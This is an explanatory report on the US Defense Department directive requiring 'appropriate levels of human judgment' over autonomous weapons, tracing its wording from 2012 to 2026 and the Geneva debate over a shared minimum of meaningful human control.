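# "Appropriate levels of human judgment": the US standard for autonomous weapons and why it has no single definition

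## The directive's phrase and the law behind it

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States' policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Its best-known provision requires that the people who use such weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is now central to the American position in international talks on autonomous weapons. American officials decline to fix one level for all cases because, they say, the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Many other governments and campaign groups find this too loose. They want a minimum of human control that every attack must meet, and many of them also want to ban some autonomous weapons.

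### The policy sentence, piece by piece

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) states near its start that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human ...".

The words "designed to allow" make the directive's sentence on human judgment a design requirement, which falls on the people who develop and buy the weapon. They must build in room for judgment through controls, displays and limits on how long and how far the weapon searches. Other paragraphs of the directive cover the weapon's use. Whoever authorizes, directs or operates it must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, and the military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate levels of judgment.

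"Commanders and operators" may make their decisions at different times and with different knowledge. An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon. The directive does not define "commander", so the word keeps its ordinary military meaning. A commander might decide on Monday that a stretch of sea is a suitable place to send a weapon, and an operator might launch it on Wednesday knowing little beyond the order. The sentence does not specify how the judgment is divided between them, or require either to be watching when the weapon fires.

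The argument over the phrase is mostly about "appropriate levels". The plural implies that the level can differ from case to case, but the directive contains no scale of levels and no test for whether a given level is high enough. The words get what meaning they have mostly from the requirements around them. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its interface must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Before approving certain new weapons for development, senior officials check for appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", which ties the level to a planned use.

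"Human judgment" means a person's decision, based on the available facts, about whether, when, where and how to use force. It differs from human control, which is the means by which people direct, limit or stop a weapon or its effects. A commander may think hard before releasing a weapon over empty ocean, yet have no way to call it back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for members of Congress, this judgment includes a human determination that those using the weapon will do so with care and within the law.

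Finally, "use of force" covers lethal and non-lethal force, as well as "non-kinetic" force, which works without physical impact. The policy sentence therefore applies to a system that jams enemy radar as well as to a missile.

### What the directive defines and what it leaves out

The directive's glossary has seventeen entries, some as technical as "state transition matrix", but it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" or even "human judgment". The entries that matter most sort weapons into classes. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The two classes differ in whether an operator must choose the target, and a semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything else by itself. It may find and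 track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has picked, time the shot and steer the missile.

The term "specific target group" caused years of confusion, and the department added a definition in 2023. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile therefore acts as a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it against a formation that scouts have located, and as an autonomous weapon when the operator sends it to search a valley for any tank of a certain model. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, called this definition the reissue's most significant clarification in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary.

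The directive classifies some autonomous weapons as "operator-supervised", meaning they let an operator step in and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage.

Seven kinds of system fall outside the directive altogether:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapon
- unguided munitions
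- munitions that the operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons

The directive excludes mines, even though a mine attacks whatever sets it off and nobody makes a decision at that moment. Separate treaties and American policies govern them. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for software that can choose and attack enemy networks on its own.

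### No requirement to approve each strike

Officials and journalists often describe these weapons by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene.

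The three terms roughly match the directive's classes of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and other autonomous weapons, but real weapons do not always fit one class. Israel's Harpy usually takes off with a programmed objective but can then circle for up to two and a half hours. For this reason, *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), a post on the blog of the law journal WJLTA, places it between the two most autonomous categories.

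None of the three terms appears in the directive. Nor does it require a human in the loop, with a person approving each strike, though many people believe it does, including some in the department itself. NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed Defense Department official who cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The claim is defensible in a loose sense, because a person activates the weapon and the chain of command answers for its use. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator after activation, and it sets the conditions on which the department may develop and field such weapons. It even exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack from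 the special senior approval, as long as they engage equipment and not people. These weapons could not qualify as autonomous if a person had to approve each shot.

People also commonly make the opposite mistake of thinking the directive bans certain kinds of weapon, when it bans none. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to imagine a hidden stockpile of killer robots. An article in Lawfare also describes the belief in a ban as a widespread misperception. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible policy office, told reporters on the day of the 2023 reissue that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

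The policy sentence therefore has to apply to weapons that select their own targets after launch. With these weapons, people exercise most or all of their judgment before activation, when they decide where to send the weapon, for how long, against what kind of target and at what risk to others nearby.

### The text from 2012 to 2026

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21 of that year. Its policy sentence is the same as the current one, except that it uses "shall be designed" instead of "will be designed". The 2012 directive also had an expiry clause, under which it would lapse in November 2022 unless the department renewed or certified it within five years. Change 1, which the department made on May 8, 2017, updated office titles and references and removed the expiry clause,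 but left the policy sentence and definitions unchanged.

The full reissue took effect on January 25, 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed it to changes in the department and in the world, and to the department's own requirement to renew directives within certain periods. Few people had asked for a broad rewrite. Before the reissue, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had argued against one, while pointing out that the old text assigned duties to a post that no longer existed. Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change", and an official news item by Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the directive's core as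 unchanged.

The department did not change the phrase or the basic definitions. Scharre remarked that changing the phrase would have been very significant, given its place in American diplomacy. But several provisions around the phrase did change, which matters because the phrase gets its content from them.

Some of the changes tighten the policy. The 2012 text limited engagements only in time, and the 2023 text also limits them in geography. Scharre reads this as barring the department from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time or geography. Other changes loosen the policy. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence" of it, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Under the old text, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior approval only if it was at the base or on the vessel it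 protected, where people could physically shut it down. The new text allows the exemption when the weapon is elsewhere on a network.

In 2023, the department also dropped a clause about lost communications. Under the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it had to be unable to select targets that no authorized person had chosen. A weapon intended to select such targets after losing its link would now count as having an autonomous mode and would ordinarily need senior approval.

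The 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the secretary of defense, 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. No new text seems to have become public by the start of December, though the department may have completed a replacement without announcing it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that the department aims to have a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons in initial operation by October 1, 2027, but none of the deadlines in that report concerns the directive.

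The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command and fits the administration's policy of faster AI adoption, but it contains no instruction to keep or remove the phrase. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the department to warn against any revision that would curtail human judgment over the use of force (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for a narrower update, limited to the definitions.

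### The duties that apply to any attack

The directive adds to the laws of armed conflict, which bind American forces whatever weapon they use. Three duties are central. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precautions require attackers to take feasible care to spare civilians. The fullest treaty statement of these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified that treaty, though it accepts the three duties in substance.

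Suppose a commander learns that the enemy has parked an ammunition truck beside a street market. Distinction permits an attack on the truck but not on the shoppers or the stalls, and it forbids the attack altogether if the truck is carrying vegetables instead. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh the people the blast would probably kill against the value of destroying that ammunition now. As a precaution, the commander might have a drone take a second look, choose a smaller warhead, or wait until the market closes.

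Suppose the commander instead sends out an autonomous weapon to find and destroy ammunition trucks across the whole district over the next two hours. Nobody will see this truck next to this market before the weapon strikes. The commander still has the same three duties, but must carry them out in advance, by judging what trucks the weapon will probably meet at that time of day and who will be near them. The larger the area and the longer the search, the less the commander can know. The directive's limits on time and geography therefore directly affect how much judgment a person can exercise.

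### Where states argue about it, and over what kind of norm

Governments discuss whether these duties are enough mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons has met since 2017. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

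Much of the argument there concerns the form a norm should take. Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright-line rule. Legislators fixed its content in advance, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to apply it. "Drive carefully" is a standard, so someone has to work out what it requires each time, depending on fog, traffic and whether children are playing by the road. The speed limit is easy to follow and to check, but it forbids driving at 35 on an empty road at dawn and permits 30 on black ice. The duty to drive carefully handles both cases sensibly, but drivers can't be sure they have complied until a court rules on what they did.

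The laws of armed conflict contain both rules and standards. The ban on blinding laser weapons is a bright-line rule, while "excessive" harm and "feasible" care are standards. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a standard, but unlike those two, it ordinarily has no court to enforce it. The department that wrote the phrase also decides, one weapon at a time, whether a design satisfies it.

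## The United States position: the right level depends on the case

The United States gave its fullest explanation for leaving the level open in an August 2018 working paper for the expert group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, operations, and domains such as land and sea. It can even differ between the functions of a single weapon, since a computer may perform some of them better than a person, while others should stay with people.

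The paper's main examples are defensive weapons: Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships; Aegis, a ship's combat system; and Patriot, an air and missile defense system. All three have automated functions that help target incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. A computer may be better at choosing where to aim a gun like Phalanx, but an officer is better placed to decide whether to switch the gun to automatic when friendly aircraft are nearby.

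On this view, more human involvement is not always better. The United States expects autonomous functions to become the more appropriate choice in more situations as engineers improve them, so the appropriate level of human judgment can fall over time. The paper sets no minimum level, but in every case it requires a human commander to make the legal judgments that distinction and proportionality involve.

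The United States repeated the 2018 passage almost word for word in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, illustrates the position by comparing two weapons. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition circling over a crowded city in search of a target.

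### The law already binds people

The first American argument against a new rule on human control is that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on people and on the parties to a conflict, never on machines. Nobody can carry out those duties without judgment, and the people who decide remain responsible whatever weapon they use.

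The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) gives examples. In one, an operator spots an enemy anti-aircraft battery and fires a missile that recognizes the battery's radar signals and steers itself to the battery. The legal analysis is almost the same as for an unguided weapon, because the operator picked the target. In another, a radar locates the source of incoming shells, and a person weighs that information before firing back.

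The hardest example is a system that shoots down incoming rockets, because the commander who switches it on doesn't know which rockets will come, if any. Under the US analysis, the commander can still respect distinction by intending to hit only incoming projectiles and using a system that reliably hits only those. For proportionality, the commander must estimate how much switching the system on would endanger civilians. The danger is smaller if stray rounds destroy themselves in flight. Precautions might include warning civilian aircraft and monitoring the system as it runs. The paper compares the commander to soldiers laying anti-tank mines, which they may lawfully do without knowing which tank will drive over them.

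The United States also described when a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military target. This depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator gives proper weight to other information, and how urgent the decision is. If such mistakes are very rare, intelligence reports support the assessment and fighting is under way, relying on it seems reasonable. If mistakes are common, nothing is urgent and the surroundings suggest the assessment is wrong, the operator should look for more information before relying on it. These factors come closer to a test of how much judgment is enough than the directive does.

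Opponents can accept all these premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises don't specify how long before a strike a person may exercise the judgment. The expert group discussed this at an online meeting in May 2025 (Varella, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, 2025). Human Rights Watch argued that someone must weigh proportionality at the time of the specific attack, because conditions change quickly. Germany and Australia thought people could exercise control earlier, before the weapon selects a target.

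### Automation as a way to carry out human intent

The United States' second argument is that human involvement serves mainly to ensure that force does what the commander and operator intended, which includes sparing civilians. Some automated functions achieve this more accurately than a person at the controls. Using them can therefore make human decisions more effective, even though it reduces manual control.

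Hellfire and Javelin missiles, for example, home in on targets that an operator has identified. The HARM missile, which attacks radars, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell find their own targets within categories that people have programmed into them, then guide themselves to those targets. The United States does not regard using either kind of weapon as handing a decision to a machine. It also points to an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to crash into the ground and returns control to the pilot afterward.

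The crash-avoidance example supports only part of the argument. It shows that taking control away from people can serve their intentions when those intentions are simple and the danger is measurable. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and a computer can measure how close they are to doing so. Targeting decisions often meet neither condition. For example, whether to attack a truck beside a market depends on facts that sensors may miss and on weighing civilian lives against a military gain.

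The 2018 paper also covers ways weapons can fail to carry out human intent. Patriot batteries have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and the United States concluded that such failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. A commander's intent can also change after an attack is authorized. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the meantime, a strike on the authorized target may still count as an "unintended engagement". The directive's time limits address this danger.

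### Why Washington prefers "judgment" to "control"

An operator can control every part of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force", as the United States put it, if the operator is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommends. Suppose a screen proposes a new target every few seconds and the operator presses "approve" each time. The operator could refuse any of the strikes, but leaves the decisions to the software by never considering whether to refuse.

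People can also exercise judgment without continuous control, as when a commander plans an attack carefully and then launches a weapon that nobody can call back. Automation may even improve judgment by taking over routine tasks, giving the operator more time to understand the wider situation. A rule about control would regulate the wrong thing if the law requires judgment, and if people can exercise judgment without continuous control and fail to exercise it even when they have control.

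The point about reflexive approval is hard to dispute, and campaigners for a treaty make a similar one. According to Varella, Human Rights Watch said at the May 2025 meeting that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has to use it. But the point also counts against the American phrase, because the directive requires weapons to be designed to allow judgment, and a tired or rushed operator may exercise none, however good the design. The Lieber Institute commentary makes this criticism, citing Israeli operators in Gaza who often spent about twenty seconds on each target an AI system had proposed.

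The United States has several objections to the word "control" itself:

- States interpret "human control" differently, which gets in the way of useful discussion.
- Control systems vary so much that a lesson about one weapon may not apply to another.
- Existing treaties on the conduct of war contain no general standard for controlling weapons. They aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is only a means to those ends.
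- Commanders and operators answer for their decisions to use force whether or not they steer the weapon by hand.

These objections mostly concern control of the weapon itself, but many supporters of a rule on control mean something broader. In September 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The American objections have less force against this version, because a commander who limits a weapon's area, duration and targets is both exercising judgment and controlling the weapon's effects.

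### Changing technology and unrestrained opponents

The United States also argues that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, because weapons technology changes quickly and best practice may change with it. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with future technology, put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives, and a threshold based on today's technology could keep it out of use. For these reasons, the United States called new international standards "impractical" and recommended that states exchange practices and review each new weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

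In its 2024 submission, the United States applied the same reasoning to definitions. It opposed defining autonomous weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by technical criteria, and quoted a comparison it had first made in 2017, that the law of war regulates how people use a rocket regardless of whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. It also warned that new bans could slow the adoption of precise "smart" weapons and leave armed forces relying on "dumb" ones that may put civilians at greater risk.

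This argument is strong against rules that name a technology, such as a ban on one type of algorithm, but weaker against rules about how people use a weapon. The directive itself has required since 2012 that engagements fit the time frame that commanders and operators intend, and that requirement has stayed in place through more than a decade of rapid change in AI.

The last argument is that a fixed limit on autonomous weapons would put the states that respect it at a military disadvantage. Some opponents will ignore any limit, and forces that obey one may react more slowly than those opponents. Neither the 2018 working paper nor the long American statement of September 2026 contains this argument, so the Lieber Institute commentary overstates when it lists it among three that "recur in every U.S. intervention" in the expert group.

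The strength of the argument depends on the limit in question. Requiring a person to approve each shot could cripple a ship's defense against a volley of missiles. But it might hinder military operations very little if someone had to set the area and duration of an attack in advance, and the directive already requires something similar of American forces.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

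American delegates have used these arguments against the compromise term in the Geneva drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Varella, the United States said at the May 2025 meeting that the term was new, that no existing law required it and that states interpreted it differently. It argued that joining judgment and control "in a single package" left even more room for different readings. It wanted the group to spell out the existing legal rules and list measures to implement them. It called the alternative "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state".

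The draft for the March 2026 session, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), still contained the compromise term. During that session the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) wrote in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that many delegations resisted the new phrase because they thought it too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that campaigns for a treaty. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, the American view was that the phrase better reflected the flexible standard in the department's policy while still meeting the law's requirements.

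The expert group used the term "good faith" in 2019, when it agreed that the law requires people to make certain judgments in good faith, using the information available at the time. "Care" probably comes from the directive, which requires people to use these weapons "with appropriate care". Both terms describe how a person should decide, so a commander could satisfy them by thinking honestly and carefully before launch, even with no way to stop the weapon afterwards.

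By September 2026 the United States was willing to accept the word "control", but not the phrase "human control". The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had changed the term to "control and human judgment". American delegates welcomed the change, according to the morning transcript of September 1 in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They noted that the group had never agreed on "human control", and that weapons have included automated measures of control for decades. Portugal objected that readers might take the new word order to permit control without a human in the loop.

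The American delegation described control and human judgment as "components of IHL compliance" that "should not be legal rules or standards". It also opposed a sentence that would have let people exercise control indirectly only if they had determined that the attack would comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States agreed that the law requires good-faith judgments, but said that it does not require "a specific determination of legal compliance" and that such a determination is not always practical. On this view, the 2018 paper leaves commanders to judge targets, civilian harm and precautions honestly in every case, but they need not make a separate finding that each use is lawful. The group went on to adopt its final report by consensus, according to a later United Nations transcript (2026).

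### The "subjective approach" objection

In May 2025, the United States complained that the rival term created a standard that varies with the state and its policies. Critics make the same charge against "appropriate levels of human judgment". If another country copied the directive's sentence into its own policy, its defense ministry could choose a much lower level and call that appropriate.

The best American reply is that "appropriate levels" is a national policy that the department applies in addition to the law, and that the United States is not asking other countries to adopt it as a treaty standard. Internationally, the United States wants a detailed account of what existing law requires. It submitted one, the Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems, to the expert group in 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

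According to a 2024 US summary, the Draft Articles prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, weapons whose attacks would always cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons whose attacks would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators. Anyone who relies on an autonomous function must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Suggested precautions include changing where or when a weapon operates, and states should provide clear controls, training, guidance and rules of engagement. Other governments could check a state's conduct against provisions like these more easily than against the word "appropriate".

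The reply answers part of the charge, because a list of specific duties leaves less room for national interpretation than a general phrase. But the United States has also used general phrases in international talks. In 2018 it told the expert group that states should take practical measures to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over any use of force", and its phrase "good faith human judgement and care" was a proposal for the international text. The Draft Articles also depend on standards such as "due diligence" and "feasible", which states can apply differently, although armed forces have long experience with some of them.

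Supporters of the compromise term can give a similar reply. Varella reported that at the May 2025 meeting Article 36, a British campaign group, called the term "overarching shorthand" that more specific obligations would have to fill in, and said the Geneva draft was already doing so. Both sides therefore wanted detail, but they disagreed over whether it should come under a common requirement of human control and whether every state would have to adopt the listed measures.

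The American position on that list weakens the US complaint about subjectivity. In September 2026 the delegation preferred a longer list of measures that support compliance, and it opposed making them always necessary. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that what states need to do to implement the law "will often be quite different from state to state", because they have different legal obligations and domestic arrangements. That is reasonable, but it accepts the variation in implementation that the United States had criticized sixteen months earlier. Under the American approach, all states would share the basic legal rules, and each could decide which measures of control its own weapons need.

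### Which states share parts of the view

Several other states have resisted a binding standard of human control, for different reasons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were among those that opposed any new binding instrument in March 2026, arguing that existing law is enough.

Israel's reasons are the closest to those of the United States. In the afternoon session of September 1, 2026, its delegate said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, suggests ongoing control while the weapon operates. The delegate said that in practice people may exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Israel therefore supported the change to "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript.

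Like the United States, Russia complains of subjectivity, but it draws a different conclusion. In May 2025 it said that the compromise term had no basis in international law and was open to different interpretations, Varella reported. Yet Russia accepts that people must exercise control over these weapons, provided each state chooses its own methods. It listed some possible methods, including limits on targets, duration and area. In September 2026 it also opposed using the anticipated effects of an attack as a test of proper control, and asked who would decide whether a state had predicted them correctly. The United States, by contrast, included anticipated effects in its proposed wording, according to the United Nations transcript.

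Turkey objected that no customary rule of human control exists yet, because state practice with autonomous weapons is still developing. A customary rule of international law needs consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires it. Turkey said it fully agreed with human control as a matter of policy. It also raised the military concern that weapons under jamming or cyberattack need enough autonomy to defend themselves and finish their missions.

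By September 2026, India was comfortable with the statement that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", but it had doubts about the measures that would follow. Its delegate said that states might adopt only one or two of them, and that some weapons cannot always be deactivated in time. India suggested asking states to take such measures "where necessary", wording that the expert group had agreed on in 2023.

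Australia agrees with the United States that human control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate legal requirement. But according to Varella, it supported "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise in May 2025. A state can therefore read existing law as the United States does and still accept a common term. The US refusal to accept one depends on its other arguments, about clarity, technology and military need.

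## The case for a shared minimum of human control

Few governments in the Geneva talks dispute that human involvement will differ from one weapon to another. But many insist that it must never fall below a minimum that applies to everyone, a condition the United States rejects. On this view, a ship's missile defense and a drone that hunts tanks can require very different amounts of human attention, but an attack with less human involvement than the minimum is unacceptable, whatever the weapon and however urgent the situation.

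### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 gave this idea its best-known name in 2013, when it urged the UK government to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In papers for the Geneva talks over the next three years, the group argued that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. It also argued that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening, does not have meaningful control. Article 36 concluded that the minimum must require more than pressing a button, and it wanted states to work out how much more.

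The group suggested four elements of human control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the result they want, the weapon and where it will operate. Someone should make a timely judgment, and timely intervention should be possible. People should be accountable for what happens.

The United States later used the same point about button-pressing to argue for "judgment" over "control". But Article 36 had already used it to explain what kind of control it meant, so the point is a weak objection to the campaigners' concept of control.

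Article 36 accepted that other adjectives might work, but it preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "appropriate" points to a particular context, while "meaningful" expresses a general principle. That difference alone is small, since a defense ministry can call almost any arrangement meaningful too. The words "over individual attacks" matter more. The directive's sentence concerns the design of a weapon, and a well-designed weapon might strike for days on one decision if the commander intended it to. Article 36's formula requires a separate exercise of control for every attack. The effect of that requirement depends largely on what counts as a single attack, and Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, sets no limit on their size or length.

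The Geneva draft of December 2025 does not contain the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" at the September 2026 session. The ICRC has kept the word. In a November 18 statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### Control over a weapon's effects

The ICRC bases its own argument on the laws of armed conflict, which governments have charged it with promoting, rather than on the adjective. According to the United Nations transcript of September 1, 2026, its delegate told the expert group that existing rules require people to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" the effects of their weapons. Direct control of the weapon is only one way to do that.

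Nobody controls an artillery shell in flight, but the gunners know roughly where and when it will land and how far the blast will reach, so they can weigh the expected harm before they fire. The user of a weapon that searches a valley for tanks does not know which tank it will hit, where, or who will be nearby. To regain control over the effects, the user has to either narrow the possibilities beforehand, perhaps by choosing a valley without villages and limiting the search to an hour, or keep a way to stop the weapon if refugees come down the road.

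Norway gave the expert group three reasons for insisting on human control as machines take over more tasks: it keeps people central to the use of force, it emphasizes that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and it requires that people can make the weapon act on their judgments. A commander's correct judgment that an attack must stop has no effect if the commander has no means of stopping it. This last reason most clearly separates Norway's view from the American one.

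Panama added that states need the concept to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a violation. Austria supported the concept for the sake of uniformity. It later warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

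The ICRC's case is strongest against weapons whose effects nobody can limit, because Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with such weapons as indiscriminate. The legal case for requiring that humans be able to intervene after launch is weaker. Norway argued that Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. That is true where reassessment is possible. But armies lawfully fire shells and unguided rockets that they cannot recall, so existing law can hardly require that every weapon be recallable.

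### What the minimum would contain

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives the minimum its most detailed content. Under it, states should take measures to ensure that:

- a responsible chain of command and control operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations
- those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
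- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning as it operates
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects

The fourth measure avoids the difficulty over intervention because a self-destruct mechanism can take the place of a person with a switch. The draft also prohibits using a weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A later version added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, the last two meaning that people can reconstruct and account for what the weapon did. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called such requirements essential to making human control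 meaningful.

None of these measures contains a number, such as a maximum area or time. The ICRC said on September 1 that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures in the chair's text, but that their details will vary from case to case and they do not "prescribe specific thresholds". Two of the measures require only that the user be able to limit the weapon's effects and to deactivate it. The ICRC added that the whole list reflects what armed forces already do with any weapon, including their existing autonomous ones.

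The case for a minimum therefore depends on context as well. A ship's missile defense might run for a few minutes, in the sky around the ship, against fast incoming objects, with an officer at the controls. A weapon that hunts warships might search an empty stretch of sea for six hours and then destroy itself. Their limits on time and area are very different, yet both satisfy the list. A weapon with no time limit would fail to satisfy it in either setting, even if people disagreed on the right number of hours.

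The list specifies which limits a state must set, but mostly leaves open how strict they must be. A government could set a time limit of one year and a geographic limit the size of a country, and claim to have complied. Only the requirement to anticipate effects, and the ordinary law behind it, could prevent this. The list does ensure that someone must set each limit and that other governments can ask what it was. The directive already requires American forces to set limits on time and geography. Supporters of a minimum want every state to do so and to accept the rest of the list.

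The ICRC wanted to go further. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is part of the case for prohibitions. It also asked that autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military objectives, whereas other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while soldiers are on the bus might strike after civilians are back on board.

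That restriction would give the minimum real content without a numerical threshold, since the user can comply with it before launch. But it would also bar an autonomous weapon from attacking a farmhouse from which enemy soldiers were firing, even where a pilot lawfully could.

### The wording from 2013 to the summer of 2026

States have discussed the subject under the CCW since 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They first reached substantial agreement on the human role in 2019, in eleven guiding principles. The principles use "human-machine interaction" as the general term rather than "control" or "judgment". This interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law, and its "quality and extent" should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.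 The principles set no minimum for the human role beyond compliance with the law. In 2023, the expert group added practical measures, including limits on the types of targets and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation.

Later that year the CCW's members gave the group a more ambitious task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group spent thirty days of formal meetings on it between 2024 and 2026. In the second session of 2024, its chair introduced a "rolling text" based on states' proposals, and revised it as the talks went on.

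Those revisions produced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which contained a word for each camp. The chair tried to find out what states thought they were agreeing to. He asked whether the phrase allowed for people sometimes exercising judgment and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. He also asked which contextual factors should determine how much human judgment and control a weapon needs, and when (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Delegates were still debating the term's meaning at their September 2025 meeting (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

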